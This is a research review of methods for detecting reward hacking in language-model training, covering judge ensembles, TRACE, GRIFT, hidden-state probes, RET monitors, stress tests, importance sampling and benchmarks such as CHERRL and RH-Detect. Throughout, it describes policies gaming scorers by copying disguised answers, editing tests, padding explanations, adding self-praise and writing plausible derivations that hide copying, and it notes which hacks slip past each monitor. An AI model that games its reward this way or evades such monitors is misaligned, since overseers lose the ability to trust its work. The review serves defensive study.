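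Panels of judges usually draw on different model families, and Adv-RM provides some support for this. Its attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B did not transfer to Nemotron 340B, even though the search had not used 340B as its second model and so had no information about what 340B would reject. As a judge, Llama 405B confirmed 99% of the attacks on the Skywork model and 82% of those on Nemotron 340B, but only 24% of those on Llama-Nemotron 70B, the one target built from a Llama model. Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, and DeepSeek-R1, from another family, confirmed 71%. This is only one comparison, but shared errors within a family would produce this pattern.

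Using judges from different model families hasn't prevented reward hacking when the judges supply the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four small models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. All four models may have shared an error, or one may have raised the average alone, such as the Qwen judge, which was the policy itself and changed during training. Recording the four scores separately would show which explanation is right.

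High agreement between model families is also weaker evidence when hacks are rare. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a Claude judge and a GPT judge looked for reward hacking in machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. On one type of task they agreed about 363 of 420 runs (86%), but in most of those runs neither reported any hacking. Both reported hacking in only 41 runs, fewer than the 57 on which they disagreed. For rare hacks, the rate at which a second judge confirms the first judge's detections is therefore more useful than overall agreement.

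Changing the question may matter more than changing the model. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the same three judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they saw the rubric and the untrained policy's when they didn't. Changing the seed or pretraining never reversed a verdict this way in these experiments. The same model can judge an answer differently when asked "Which claims in this answer are false?" than when asked "Does the answer mention the following points?" That is only one experiment, and someone still has to decide which question matches what the designers want.

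### What happens when training avoids disagreement

A penalty for disagreement changes which hacks are rewarded. In the earlier example, the honest response scores 3.5 with all five reward models, and the hack scores 8 with one and 3 with the rest. Both cautious rules reject that hack. A second hack that scores 4 with all five models beats the honest response under every rule, because its mean and minimum are both 4 and its variance is zero. Under the mean, the two hacks earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over the other. Under the cautious rules, only the second hack, which exploits an error all five models share, beats the honest response.

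With the disagreement penalty, a rollout that exploits one reward model's mistake no longer scores highly, so the only errors that still raise the reward are those that all the models make. This happens even if the policy doesn't detect the ensemble or try to deceive it. The penalty helps, as the higher gold scores of Coste and colleagues show, but it makes disagreement less useful for monitoring. In their noisy-label runs, the variance among the reward models rose by only about 20% with the penalty, compared with 2.5 times without it. An engineer who saw only the variance couldn't tell whether the penalty had removed all the hacks or only those the models disagreed on.

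Rewarding agreement directly can lead to complete agreement on wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science problems and rewarded for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts. By step 846, it answered 0 to every problem. All its attempts agreed, so the reward was at its maximum and disagreement was zero. In two published examples, the model worked out the correct answer in its reasoning and then replaced it with 0, which anyone reading the rollouts would have noticed.

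A scorer that has no influence on the reward avoids part of this problem, because training doesn't directly suppress its disagreement. But it has to differ from the scorers in the reward. In the example with 80% shared error, suppose the average of five scorers selects the winner, and a sixth scorer of the same kind only monitors. The winner is overrated by 1.55, and the sixth scorer rates it just 0.07 below the average of the five. That gap reveals about 5% of the overrating, compared with 20% when a single scorer selects the winner. A similar monitor adds less as the ensemble removes more of the individual errors, so the monitor should come from another model family and answer a different question.

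## Which signals does training itself offer?

A scorer from another model family still receives only the finished rollout, but the engineers who run the training have much more access. They can compute the policy's gradients, read its hidden states, stop it halfway through its reasoning and make it answer, and have the scorer grade altered copies of the same response.

### Making the policy answer early

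The simplest way to use the reasoning is to have another language model read it and look for signs of cheating. Such a *reasoning monitor* works only if the policy writes down what it is doing. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. The models learned to copy the ID but still wrote out plausible derivations, one of which reached the right number through a mistake.

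Their method, TRACE, measures how much of the reasoning the policy needs to earn its reward:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after each tenth of its length.
2. At each point, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the policy has to answer at once.
3. Grade the forced answers with the usual scorer and take the average. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per point.
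4. Plot this average against the share of the reasoning kept. The TRACE score is the area under the curve.

Suppose an honest solution earns nothing until 60% of the reasoning is in place, and its expected reward then climbs steadily to 1. The area under the curve of expected reward against the fraction of reasoning is 0.2. A policy that copies the answer might already earn 0.9 after the first tenth, which gives an area of about 0.9. A rollout counts as a hack if its area is above the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

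None of these steps uses a label. The researchers needed an oracle only to test the method. For the hints, they replaced the original hint with a wrong one and counted a rollout as a hack if the policy then failed.

TRACE outperformed a 72-billion-parameter reasoning monitor by more than 65% in mathematics and a 32-billion-parameter one by more than 30% in coding. When used to identify a single trained model's hacks, TRACE had an F1 score close to 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor, and 0.6 in coding, compared with less than 0.1. KL divergence and reasoning length did not help detect the hacking, because they changed in much the same way whether or not the training data contained the loophole.

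TRACE assumes that hacking takes less reasoning than solving the task. This assumption fails on easy tasks, where an honest policy also reaches the answer early. It can also fail when training makes the policy wordier. If an honest rollout reaches the answer after 400 of its 500 tokens, the area is about 0.2. If the policy later learns to add 1,500 tokens of checking, the area rises to 0.8, even though it solves the problem the same way. The researchers suggest measuring this inflation on clean questions, but this requires finding such questions first.

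A hack that takes more work causes the opposite error. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the hinted answer with a calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. Policies took longer to exploit hints that needed up to three steps, but all of them ended with nearly full reward. A policy that has to work out the hint can't answer early, so its TRACE score should be lower. The large reasoning monitor caught these hacks better than it caught direct copying, because the policy had to write the calculation down, so it makes sense to run both TRACE and the monitor.

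The threshold, which is the untrained policy's average score, is also crude. If the scores were spread evenly around that average, half of the untrained policy's rollouts would count as hacks. If the policy already copied some hints, the average would be higher and TRACE would miss more hacks. A high percentile of the initial scores, which the researchers mention as an option, seems better. They also expect that a policy penalised for high TRACE scores would learn hacks that work only after the full reasoning, though they didn't test this.

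### Gradient fingerprints

For a given rollout, the gradient is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that rollout more likely. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, suspected that a copied answer and a derived one pull the parameters in different directions even when the written reasoning looks equally good. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

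1. Find the five layers whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before.
2. Attach a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to each of these layers, and compute the rollout's gradient for the adapters only.
3. Shorten the result by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, and scale it to length 1. This is the rollout's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
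5. Read the 16 rollouts nearest the centre of each cluster, and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

If d_h and d_c are a rollout's squared distances from the centres of the hacking and clean clusters, its hacking score is

exp(−d_h) / [exp(−d_h) + exp(−d_c)].

On multiple-choice logic questions, where a policy can earn the reward by guessing, GRIFT's F1 score was about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 40% for a reasoning monitor. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the 80% measures agreement with GPT-5's reading of the reasoning. In coding, where the labels came from swapping hints, GRIFT scored about 80%, TRACE about 60% and the monitor about 10%. In mathematics, GRIFT detected hacks at the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE scored at most 53%. TRACE's near-perfect result in mathematics came from later checkpoints, after the hacking policy had begun to earn more reward than an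 honest one.

GRIFT depends on a reader's judgment of 32 rollouts. In the experiments, the reader was a strong language model that didn't know the loophole. This worked even though the reasoning monitor did so badly. Deciding which of two groups looks worse is easier than judging every rollout separately.

The clustering also needs a reasonable mix of hacks and honest work. GRIFT's F1 score in mathematics dropped once hacks exceeded 90% of rollouts, because the clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. This should also cause trouble when hacks are rare. If they make up 2% of rollouts, the two clusters will probably reflect some other difference, such as the type of problem, and the 32 most typical rollouts may include no hacks.

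GRIFT has also helped repair a policy. The researchers stopped training before hacking took over, sampled new responses, kept those with correct final answers, removed any that GRIFT flagged and fine-tuned the model on the rest. In mathematics, true accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for a random selection of correct answers and 35.0% for a selection by TRACE. Continuing the original training would have cut accuracy to 5.7%. In coding, only GRIFT's selection improved on the starting point, from 19.6% to 23.3%. Training without the loophole gave 48.4% in mathematics and 36.5% in coding, so fine-tuning did not recover most of the lost performance.

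### Probes on hidden states

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. It learns from labelled examples, unlike energy loss, which is computed from hidden states with a fixed formula. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time.

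How well a detector works depends heavily on the labels used to train it. *hacktrace* (2026) trained detectors on code written by a Llama model that could edit its own tests. Detectors trained on whether the model had taken a shortcut ranked shortcuts above other attempts at the same problem 84–99.5% of the time, compared with 45–70% for detectors trained on the outcome. Training a useful detector therefore requires someone to have identified which attempts took shortcuts.

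Once they have, the probe may be unnecessary. Of the 2,529 shortcuts in the test data, 2,506 involved tampering with the tests, which a simple file comparison could have revealed. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* makes this point about training in general. In the post's experiment, the hacks that emerged were low-effort and obvious. Subtler hacks, for which a probe would be most valuable, almost never appeared, so training had no chance to reinforce them. That may not hold for stronger policies, which can find subtler hacks.

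Engineers can create examples of reward hacking before the policy produces any. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on a collection of reward hacks and another on ordinary data, then trained its monitor on the difference between the two. Wong and colleagues trained their probes on data from outside the coding environment and set the threshold so that 5% of the honest examples in a validation set would trigger it. At 256 rollouts per step, that rate would give about 13 false alarms per step if no rollout were a hack.

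The policy's hidden states also change during training, so a probe can go out of date. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained policies on Countdown, a number puzzle, with probe scores as a penalty on the reward. The policies could cheat by opening a file named target.txt. The original probe became less reliable in some checkpoints, but a newly fitted probe scored 0.97–0.98 in every checkpoint, so the information was still in the hidden states in a different form. Refitting took new labels, which were easy to get because the logs record whether a policy opened the file.

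Researchers can also run the policy's rollouts through a frozen copy of the starting model and apply the probe to that copy's hidden states, which don't drift. As a training penalty, this method matched the best alternative on Countdown and gave the highest rate of honest solutions when the researchers moved the policies to chess. But the frozen model receives only the text. If the policy copies an answer and writes a convincing derivation, the copying happens in the policy's hidden states and may not be detectable in the frozen model's.

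### A monitor that outlasts its checkpoint

The most direct test of whether a hidden-state monitor keeps working through training dates from November 2026. It uses Representational Effective Theory (RET), which Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) modelled on thermodynamics in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*. Temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking each molecule, and RET is meant to give a similarly short description of what a language model is doing.

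Let x_t be the hidden states of a middle layer up to token t. An encoder f compresses them into a *macrostate* of 128 numbers, z_t = f(x_t), and a predictor T guesses the next macrostate from the current one. Training minimises

‖T(f(x_t)) − f̄(x_{t+1})‖₁,

where f̄ is a slowly updated copy of f. Details that change unpredictably from one token to the next don't help the prediction, so the encoder tends to discard them and keep whatever persists. This step requires no labels. When the researchers grouped the macrostates of a model solving mathematics problems, the groups resembled phases of work, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking candidate answers.

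In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a RET monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model. After reinforcement learning made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor detected it in a later checkpoint and located it within the rollout. The macrostates moved from problem solving to reasoning about the exploit and then to carrying it out.

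The monitor was not trained on model-generated hacks. It could still reflect its designer's idea of hacking, since the earlier RET paper trained probes on synthetic reasoning written to show the target behaviour. A slow-changing summary may survive training better than raw hidden states, but the evidence from one coding model is weak. The comparison with the Countdown probe is also uneven, because the policy in that case was trained against the probe's score. In agents, hidden states alone may not be enough. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents in simulated households and a web shop and concluded that mitigation must also account for the situation in which an agent makes its choice.

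### Changing what shouldn't matter

If an engineer renames run_tests() just before grading, a legitimate program keeps its full 3.5 points, while a program that defined its own run_tests() loses the points for passing. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* generalises this idea with its *evaluator stress test*. In simulated physical tasks, the test changes the physics slightly and checks whether the agent's high reward disappears, which would suggest that the agent was exploiting a bug.

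For written answers, the test produces five versions with new formatting and the same content, and five with rephrased or condensed content and the same formatting. With s as the judge's score for answer y,

- Δ_format = s(y) − average score of the reformatted versions;
- Δ_content = s(y) − average score of the reworded versions;
- G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a small constant. An answer counts as gaming the judge if G is above 0.6, a threshold that the researchers tuned on human labels.

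The ratio G is unreliable. The paper treats it as a number between 0 and 1, but in the paper's example of a repetitive, heavily formatted answer, Δ_format is 0.31 and Δ_content is −0.12, so G is about 1.6. If Δ_format is 0.02 and Δ_content is 0.01, G is 0.67 and the test flags an answer whose score hardly depends on formatting. Engineers would do better to monitor Δ_format directly.

The researchers combined the stress test with a check on whether the reasoning is valid and a tracker that compares the judge's scores with human ones. Across four tasks and two judges, the combination had about 72% precision and 75% recall. The paper's headline figures of 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall come from its best pairing, summaries judged by GPT-4. Removing the stress test lowered the F1 score from 0.734 to 0.694, so most of the performance came from the other two detectors. The tracker needs new human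 scores throughout training.

Among hacks that don't depend on format, the stress test caught only 14% of confident false claims, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of invented citations, while the human-score tracker caught 67–71% of these cases. The stress test misses most invented citations because they earn the same credit in a paragraph as in a bulleted list. A different alteration, such as replacing the source with one that doesn't exist and checking whether the score changes, could expose them, but someone has to suspect citations first.

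### Estimating the rate of hacks nobody has seen

The signals so far apply to hacks that the policy already produces. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure a policy's tendency to hack while hacks were still too rare to observe. Its method, *importance sampling*, draws the opening words of the reasoning, z, from a second model q that hacks often. The policy p continues from there, and a weight corrects for the unusual opening:

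P(hack) = average over z from q of [p(z)/q(z) × (1 if the policy hacks, 0 if not)].

Suppose the policy produces a certain kind of opening once in a million rollouts, q produces it once in a hundred, and the policy hacks in 4% of its continuations from that opening. Hacks that begin this way then occur in one of every 25 million of the policy's rollouts, which ordinary sampling could hardly measure.

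The estimate is useful only if q's openings are ones the policy might write. EleutherAI produced them by *reasoning interpolation*. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the policy on coding questions followed directly by exploits, then let it reason before answering. Because the fine-tuning data contained no reasoning, the copy's reasoning stayed close to the policy's usual style while leading towards exploits. The first five words of these openings were typically about 440,000 times as probable under the policy as those of openings written by Claude, and they led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

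The policy was GPT-OSS-20B, and the grading of the test problems had ten kinds of deliberate flaws. The estimates compare with the true rates as follows.

| Checkpoint | Estimated share of hacks | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the probability estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Later estimates exceeded 100% because a few samples with huge weights dominated the average.

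The method failed early on because it assumed that a policy reasons about an exploit before carrying it out. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 hacks found had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning and looked accidental. By checkpoint 44, only 17% lacked such words. A monitor that looks for stated intentions could therefore miss hacking when it is easiest to stop.

The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. The researchers fitted a slope to the first few estimates for each kind of exploit and used it to predict whether the policy would ever hack in more than 10% of attempts. With estimates up to about checkpoint 14, the slopes ranked every case that later exceeded this threshold above every case that didn't. Openings from an unrelated model gave an AUROC of 0.82, and Claude's openings did no better than chance.

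EleutherAI concedes that this task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had never trained on exploits, so the task was mostly to use the slopes to distinguish those models from the one that had. The training was also supervised fine-tuning on worked exploits, which gives a smoother learning curve than reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues' forecasts have passed a harder test on real reinforcement-learning runs, but their method needs labelled reference runs.

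*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for an early sign of reward hacking in the policy's hidden states. It shows every checkpoint the same candidate solutions and asks the policy to assess them. Probes then track how the policy represents a solution's correctness, its likely proxy reward and ways to exploit the scorer. Because the solutions stay the same, a change in the probe readings can't come from the policy writing different programs. Someone has to determine each candidate's true reward, but only once.

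### How much each signal requires people to know

The table orders the signals from the least prior knowledge of the hack to the most.

| Signal | What someone must know about the hack | Hacks likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | That it takes less reasoning than the task | Those that need long calculation |
| GRIFT | Enough to recognise it among 32 rollouts | Those that are still rare |
| RET monitor | Probably what reasoning about an exploit looks like in general | Accidental ones, with ordinary reasoning |
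| Evaluator stress test | Which feature of the response it relies on | Those that survive the alteration |
| Probe trained on acts | Labelled examples of the act | Those unlike the examples |
| Importance sampling | Working exploits for the problems in question | Those that nobody has thought of |

Engineers can use the signals at the top to learn what they need to know to use the others. Wang, Joshi and colleagues divided rollouts into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model how the clusters differed. The model identified the problem IDs as the loophole, which it couldn't do when a reasoning monitor had sorted the rollouts. An engineer who knows about the IDs can replace them with wrong ones, label each rollout by whether the policy still succeeds, and train a probe on those labels. The probe takes little enough compute to run on every rollout, whereas TRACE with ten cut-off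 points needs 50 extra answers per rollout.

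## How well do detectors do when the right answer is known?

Researchers could compute F1 scores for TRACE, GRIFT and the probes only because they knew which rollouts were hacks. Each team also chose its own tasks, hacks and labels, so a method that scores 80% may not be better than one that scores 70%. A better test uses a training run where the experimenters can compute the true reward but don't give it to the detector. They then check the detector's output against the true reward.

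### What to measure

For verdicts on single rollouts, the usual measures are

- *recall*, the share of hacks that the detector flags;
- *precision*, the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks;
- the *false-positive rate*, the share of honest rollouts that the detector flags.

The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). For a detector that monitors a whole run, *delay* is the step at which it raises the alarm minus the step of onset, so it depends on how the experimenters define onset.

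A test of label-free detectors has to hide the true reward from them, and some tests don't. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on evaluator stress tests, reported 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for six detectors in video games, simulated robots and similar environments. But two of the six take the true reward as an input. One compares it with the proxy reward, and the other raises an alarm when the two stop correlating. Wolf and colleagues likewise used maximum mean discrepancy, a drift statistic, to compare proxy rewards with gold rewards, so neither their method nor those two detectors would work without ground truth.

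The labels also have to cover rollouts that no detector flags. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, reviewers read every solution that any method had flagged and assumed the rest were honest. This gives a sound count of false alarms but treats any hack that every method missed as honest work. Extra tests that the model never sees can't fully replace reviewers. They failed some honest programs that didn't generalise, and they passed one solution in which a Gemini model had edited the visible test file.

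### CHERRL: planting a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the truth available by planting the hack themselves. Their test bed, CHERRL, uses GRPO to train Qwen3-4B either to follow instructions or to answer medical questions. One judge scores each response against a rubric, and a second judge looks only for a planted feature. The policy's reward is

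proxy reward = clean score + α × b,

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main runs. The four features are certain words or phrases, a friendly tone at the end, praise for the response itself, and a rigid three-part layout.

The clean score stands in for the true reward, although it comes from another language model, Qwen3.5-27B. In a sample from 24 steps, the model's scores differed from those of two of the researchers by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy also trains against this judge, so it could exploit the judge's faults, and CHERRL would count the result as genuine quality.

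Onset is the first step that meets two conditions, after smoothing over five steps:

1. The average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score reaches 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
2. Among responses with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, the share with the planted feature reaches 15, 20, 25 or 30%.

These thresholds give 12 combinations. The most frequent result is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results form an interval around it. Because each planted feature adds 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that the second judge found the feature in 20% of responses. Onset therefore marks when a feature becomes common, even if the clean score is still rising. It comes earlier than the onset in SimHack, where half of the rollouts must be hacks.

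Six of the eight combinations of task and feature led to hacking. The friendly tone became common in medical answers by step 68, while self-praise did not become common in the instruction-following task until step 478. Hacking did not emerge with the friendly tone in instruction-following or with the three-part layout in medical answers. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover the bonus in time.

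They attribute the differences in timing to how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. In medical answers, the odds of a friendly ending were about the same for successful and unsuccessful responses (a ratio of 1.02). For self-praise the ratio was 0.57, and onset came at step 460. Ordinary training seems to spread features that accompany good answers, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. If so, the earliest hacks may be the hardest to distinguish from good answers.

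A larger bonus also made hacking start earlier. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for a planted phrase in medical answers from step 133 to step 70. Part of this shift follows from how onset is defined, since a larger bonus produces the same gap with fewer hacks. But the phrase also first reached 20% prevalence earlier, at step 80 instead of step 139.

CHERRL reports one onset for each main setting, so chance may explain some of these differences. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, evaluate their interventions over several random seeds.

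The damage also varied with the bonus. On the medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained on the clean score alone scored 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score to 36.1. The models trained with the phrase and tone bonuses scored 44.4 and 43.2, worse than with clean training but better than with no training. *Correlated Proxies* counts a run as hacking only if the true reward falls below its starting level, so by this benchmark those two runs would not count.

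### An agent that reads the training log

The same researchers built a detector for these runs, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA). It is a language model with tools for opening any training step, counting patterns with Python code and keeping notes on its hypotheses. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. It ends by either reporting when reward hacking began or reporting none.

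Two comparison detectors ran on the same model as RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus. A step-by-step monitor read three responses, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step without seeing the others. Claude Code, a general coding agent, received the same log as RHDA but not its special tools. The table shows the onset each detector reported.

| Run | Reference onset (interval) | RHDA | General coding agent | Step-by-step monitor |
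|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alarm |
| Medical, phrase | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alarm |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alarm |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

RHDA was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the layout run, where the habit spread so gradually that the interval covers 142 steps. RHDA's estimate falls within that interval. The step-by-step monitor missed all three medical runs, even when it was given the scores. Its alarm at step 332 in the last run came 146 steps before the planted habit became common, so counting it as a detection is generous.

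Comparing early rollouts with late ones helps because many of these hacks look normal in isolation, such as a medical answer that ends by inviting the patient to "feel free" to ask more questions. A monitor that reads one step at a time may not flag that ending even if every answer has it. RHDA samples steps from the whole run, looks for something that has become more common, counts it at several steps and then searches the range where the count rises. In one trial, it found the "feel free" endings and dated their onset to step 91, which exactly matched the reference.

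The search has to include the middle of the run. In a trial during development, an agent with a different language model compared little more than the first and last steps. It recognised the hacking but placed the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

RHDA also used about 16 times as many tokens as the step-by-step monitor, although a run still cost only about five cents. Reading more responses could help by itself, because a sample of three misses a feature found in 20% of responses about half the time. The test therefore can't separate the value of comparing steps from the value of reading more responses. The general coding agent also found all six hacks, with an average error of 33 steps, which suggests that unrestricted access to the whole log matters more than RHDA's special tools.

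A detector can correctly identify when reward hacking began but misidentify the exploit. In the last run, the general coding agent named a step inside the interval but blamed a formatting exploit, when the actual exploit was self-praise. This still counts as a success in the test, though an engineer who acted on the diagnosis would fix the wrong part of the scorer.

The test also doesn't show how long detection would lag during live training, because RHDA read the logs of finished runs. Identifying step 482 from a complete log is easier than raising an alarm at step 482, when the new behavior has only just appeared.

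Wang and colleagues did not report how often the detectors raise false alarms on clean runs. They scored the detectors only on the six runs with hacking, although the two runs without hacking and the runs trained on the clean score alone would have been natural controls. A detector that names an onset in every run would have no misses in this test. False alarms are a serious risk for a method that looks for changes, since honest training also changes a policy's style. At least one of the six runs was also used during RHDA's development, so the results may be better than they would be on a new run.

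### A true reward that a computer can calculate

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* replaces the clean judge with an exact calculation. Its tasks concern authorisation policies, which are ordered lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the user's role, the type of data and earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a computer can check them all. The model receives the rules, the case and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining why the policy allowed or blocked the action.

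A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever the values of the other features. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any feature would make it insufficient. An explanation's precision P is the share of its cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Its recall R is the largest share it cites of any single minimal sufficient reason. The true reward is the F1 score of P and R, minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision.

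The researchers then trained policies against seven kinds of flawed verifier. One of these, the *sufficiency proxy*, rewards an explanation to the extent that its cited features settle the decision, without penalising irrelevant ones. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, which gives a true reward of 0.55. The proxy gave it 1.00, because an explanation that cites almost every feature leaves out little that could change the decision.

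### Auditing a verifier before training

The exact reward also makes it possible to audit a verifier before training a policy against it. The researchers wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 cases, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and compared the verifier's scores with the true rewards. The audit gives two numbers:

- *Selection error* is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half an error.
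- The *signed gap* is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. A positive gap means that the verifier is optimistic.

The table shows the audit results and the true reward on 96 held-out cases after 150 training steps. The starting policy scored 0.731. Two figures in the last column are from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
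|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| One policy rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Coarse feature groups | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |

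Training followed four patterns. In one, the sufficiency and recall verifiers led to hacking by padding explanations with extra cited features. In the first sufficiency run, the proxy ended at 0.940 on the held-out cases while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. During training, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, as they did in most of the runs, so monitoring response length would have missed the padding. Counting cited features would have revealed it, but someone would have had to think of tracking that number.

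The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave nearly every rollout full marks, which left the policy with little to learn from. In GRPO-style training, a group with equal scores produces no update, and this happened in 137 of 150 steps. Random errors weakened the reward signal and did about as much harm as the sufficiency proxy, but the noisy verifier's scores stayed below the true reward, so they gave no false impression of success. The last three verifiers in the table were mostly harmless because they usually ranked explanations correctly, even when their scores were wrong.

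Selection error alone doesn't predict the pattern, since the sufficiency proxy and the noisy verifier have almost the same error. The sign of the gap separates them. To recognise starvation in advance, an engineer also needs a short trial run to see how often all the rollouts in a group score the same. The researchers summarised the relation as

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with an update,

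where damage is the shortfall in true reward compared with training on the exact reward. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

This audit needs labels, because someone has to know the true ranking of the test explanations. They are needed only once, before training, when no policy is being optimized against the scorer. In other fields, engineers could write good, incomplete and padded answers to a few dozen prompts and check whether the scorer ranks them correctly. Such an audit tests only the faults that someone thought to include, so without padded explanations this one would have provided little evidence about padding.

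### Which results replicated

The researchers repeated the experiments with different software, two small models and several technical variations. The sufficiency proxy still overrated explanations in every configuration, by 0.14 to 0.31. Policies trained on it always ended with lower scores than those trained on the exact reward, and in seven of ten comparisons the difference exceeded two standard errors. The four patterns also appeared again in the two configurations that tested the full set of verifiers.

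The amount of damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision of the model's weights accounted for the difference. The constants in the formula fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage per unit of selection error, by an estimated factor of 3.2, but the interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. An engineer can therefore use the audit to rank verifiers by risk, but not to forecast how much performance a run will lose.

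The starting policy also mattered. With a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, the damage was too small to distinguish from zero. After longer preparation on example explanations, the same model lost 0.087. A finding of no clear damage with a weak policy may therefore not hold for a better one.

In another test, on five real authorisation policies, the hacked model had the highest average F1 score, 0.779, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. It cited nearly every feature, which raised its recall to 96.5% and lowered its precision only slightly. Engineers who look only at the average can therefore miss a hack, even when their measure of quality is exact.

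### Detecting hacks in single transcripts

CHERRL and the exact-oracle study each cover a narrow set of hacks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on a wider range by combining eleven public datasets, which contain 92,761 entries in total. The main test used 5,021 transcripts from six of these datasets, and about half of the transcripts were hacks. Six language models with no special training read each transcript and estimated the probability that it contained reward hacking.

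Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, consist of long records of agents using tools. This TRACE is a collection of coding transcripts, unrelated to the method of the same name that cuts reasoning short. The table compares accuracy on these two datasets with accuracy on the other four, at a probability threshold of 50%.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | Accuracy, other datasets |
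|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 0.960 | 9.4% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

For four of the five detectors with complete results, accuracy was 11 to 16 points lower on the agent records, and recall was 25 to 28 points lower. Length may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in their tasks, labels and kinds of hack. But the agent records are the closest to what agents produce in current training, so the lower figures are a better guide to how detectors would do there.

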